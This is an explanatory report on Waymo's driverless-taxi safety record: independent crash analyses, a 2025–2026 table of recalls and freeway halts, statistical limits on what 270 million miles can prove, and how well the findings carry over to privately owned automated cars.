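The most thorough independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. It examined the reports that companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The study excluded about a quarter of these, including cases where a human was driving and some that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm hitting the car.

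The researchers then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22 percent. This filter matters because companies report trivial bumps that ordinary drivers don't.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be between roughly 60 and 76 percent. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, close to Waymo's own estimate. The cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40 percent less often.

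In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate by 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. It was 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Deciding which crashes people would report is subjective, and Waymo supplied the mileage figures. Still, researchers with no stake in the company reached a similar conclusion by a different method.

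Outsiders can also check individual crashes. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* points out that anyone can download Waymo's crash data. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 and judged that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of them.

The result can depend on which drivers Waymo is compared with. The group Impact NYC reported that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire drivers but a significantly higher rate of serious ones. Miller (2026) says that claim is wrong. Waymo knows of no public crash and mileage data on professional drivers that cover a wide range of outcomes, so it is still unclear how its cars compare with good taxi drivers.

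None of these results apply to other companies. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* puts the crash rate of Tesla's taxi service in Austin at nearly four times that of human drivers, based on 14 crashes. That estimate is rough because it counts low-speed bumps that a human driver might never report. Most companies don't publish their driverless mileage, and US rules don't require them to. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies, but that mix can't show how often cars crash.

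For years the main public evidence was California's "disengagement" reports, which counted the times a test driver took over or the software handed back control. Those reports are now mostly of historical interest, because companies counted disengagements differently and driverless taxis have no test driver to take over.

### Misjudgments, broken parts and power cuts

Waymo's recent recalls came from software that misjudged a situation. The table lists five recalls and two stoppages from December 2025 to November 2026.

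| Date | Event | What happened | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | School-bus recall, 25E084 | Cars stopped for a bus, then set off while its red lights were still flashing | Misjudged situation |
| December 2025 | San Francisco power cut | Taxis disrupted traffic | Outside power failure and the company's response |
| May 2026 | Flood recall, 26E026 | On faster roads, cars could slow down for deep water but not stop | Misjudged situation |
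| June 2026 | Construction-zone recall, 26E035 | Cars could drive into freeway construction zones at speed | Misjudged situation |
| November 2026 | Closed-lane recall, 26E086 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Misjudged situation |
| November 2026 | Police-signal recall | A car did not stay stopped for an officer's hand signals | Misjudged situation |
| November 2026 | Nationwide freeway halt | Waymo took all its cars off freeways | A regulator's ban after the closed-lane incidents |

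The table lists no broken parts. This fits the view that backup systems handle most hardware faults, but it is weak evidence, because Waymo can replace a failed connector in one taxi without a recall. The reports to NHTSA cover crashes, so they don't show how often a backup motor or computer had to take over. Waymo could settle much of the argument by publishing that number.

The freeway incidents show how one program can lead many cars into the same mistake. According to The Washington Times (2026), five Waymos entered construction zones around Phoenix on 19 April, and seven drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards.

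The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three came after Waymo updated the software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

At the earlier rate of eight incidents in 37 days, Waymo had about a 50% chance of going three days without an incident even if the update did nothing. Such a short run is weak evidence that the update worked, just as one test drive without a fault is weak evidence that a worn plug is sound.

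California's regulator then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide for the second time in 2026. Its taxis kept running on city streets. The closed-lane recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars and still had no final remedy at the end of November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

Other fixes also fell short. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened a new inquiry into Waymo's school-bus violations because most of them came after the company's update. Koopman and Junko, in *Weekly News*, see a habit of announcing quick fixes, finding more problems and then issuing a recall. The school-bus and closed-lane cases support that criticism. The police-signal recall followed a collision, and Waymo finished that update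 before it filed the recall.

The San Francisco power cut was a different kind of failure. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that automated cars generally stop and request remote help when they cannot determine what to do. He saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and blamed an "operational management failure". A blackout can trigger many requests at once. In a hypothetical case where 20 assistants each answer one request a minute and 200 cars request help at the same moment, the last car waits ten minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. A fleet with no faulty cars can still block the streets because all the cars depend on the same few people.

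### What 270 million miles can prove

When an event hasn't happened yet, statisticians can still put an upper limit on its rate. If events occur independently at a constant rate, then

chance of no events = e^(−rate × miles)

The chance of seeing no events is 5 percent when the rate times the miles equals about 3, and smaller at higher rates. No events in 270 million miles therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 3 in 270 million, or one per 90 million miles.

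The United States has about one road death per 80 million miles driven, based on roughly 40,000 deaths and 3.2 trillion miles a year. Even with no deaths in 270 million miles, Waymo could barely claim to match the national average.

The comparison is also loose, because the national figure includes freeways and country roads. The zero is an assumption. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries and agrees that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately. The table shows how few events it would take to weaken the claim.

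| Events in 270 million miles | Upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | One per 90 million miles |
| 1 | One per 57 million miles |
| 2 | One per 43 million miles |

Waymo would need to drive about 1.2 billion miles without a death to show that its cars cause 80 percent fewer deaths than the national average. The RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock warned in 2016 that such proof could take hundreds of millions or even hundreds of billions of miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Waymo has driven enough miles to assess its record on injuries, which are common enough to count, but not yet on deaths.

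The mileage is even weaker evidence that the electronics meet their safety targets. At an average of 15 mph, 270 million miles takes 18 million hours. If no dangerous steering failure occurred in that time, we could be about 95% confident that the rate was below one in 6 million hours. The ASIL D target, fewer than one in 100 million hours, is about 17 times stricter.

Past mileage is also an imperfect guide to the future, for several reasons.

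Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, but each update can introduce a mistake that was not present during the earlier miles. The fleet covered about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week, so a release that runs for six weeks collects about 23 million miles. Even if no events occurred in that distance, the upper limit on their rate would still be about one per 8 million miles.

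The injury record offers some reassurance on this point. Waymo's overall reduction in injuries was 82 percent at the end of 2025. Waymo (2026) gives the same figure for March 2026, and it had not changed by June. If the last 100 million miles had been only as safe as human driving, the overall reduction would have fallen to about 52 percent, so the recent releases, taken together, must have been about as good as the earlier ones. Next month's release could still be bad, which is why companies usually start small. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes the common practice of introducing a new type of automated vehicle on a few roads and expanding if nothing surprising happens.

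The cars' age is another reason. A Waymo now covers roughly 45,000 miles a year, so its moving parts wear quickly. But corrosion, damp and slow changes inside chips depend partly on time, and most of the fleet's miles date from 2025 and 2026. Ford's worn steering sensors were still failing in cars 6 to 11 years old, an age no large fleet of driverless cars has reached.

The calculation assumes that events are independent, so shared faults are the most serious problem for it. A faulty update or a blackout can affect thousands of cars on the same day. Researchers need to count blackouts rather than miles to learn how a fleet performs in them, and a record of 270 million miles may include only one or two big blackouts.

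Rare events will also become routine as fleets grow. Koopman's *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* argues that every tenfold increase in cars brings new problems. Ten times as many Waymos would drive about 2 billion miles a year. Something that happens once in 90 million miles would then happen about 22 times a year, even if the cars were as safe as they are now.

### Would the results hold for privately owned cars?

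Only part of the evidence from taxis applies to cars that people own. Software that detects pedestrians well in a taxi should also do so in a private car, as long as the sensors are clean and correctly aligned. But a taxi company decides where its cars drive, how often mechanics inspect them and when to scrap them.

In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Walker Smith and Wansley (2026) expect taxi fleets to improve safety more than personal automated cars would, because companies can maintain their vehicles carefully and replace them regularly. The average car in the United States is more than twelve years old. By that age, its electrical connectors and solder joints have been through thousands of cold starts, and its second or third owner may know nothing about earlier repairs.

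Ownership also affects how fast a fix reaches the road. NHTSA records that every Waymo covered by the flood recall had an interim update by 20 April 2026. The formal notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), followed on 6 May. Honda's gearbox recall, by contrast, had reached 88 percent of cars after 20 months. Remote updates can narrow that gap for software faults, as they did in Tesla's steering recall, but they can't replace a corroded plug.

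A taxi company can also stop offering a service that has become unsafe. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim response to the floods, and it stopped driving on freeways in response to the closed lanes. An owner who paid for a car that drives itself to work on the freeway would resent losing that function for months, so the manufacturer would have a commercial reason to hesitate before switching it off.

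Private owners can also put off repairs. Suppose one of two steering channels has failed, and the other fails once in 100,000 hours. A taxi that finishes its shift and goes to the depot might drive 10 more hours, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing both channels. An owner who ignores the warning for 200 hours of driving has a 1 in 500 chance. Some owners would probably wait because of the cost, which was about $1,000 for the Escape owner.

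A manufacturer could reduce this risk by blocking automated driving when a self-check fails or an inspection is overdue. If the car has a steering wheel, the owner could still drive it to a garage. But this works only for faults that the car detects, and a worn connector may pass every check while the car is parked. Before applying Waymo's figures to private cars, a manufacturer would need a record from old cars with ordinary owners, driven on the snowy and rural roads that the current figures barely include.
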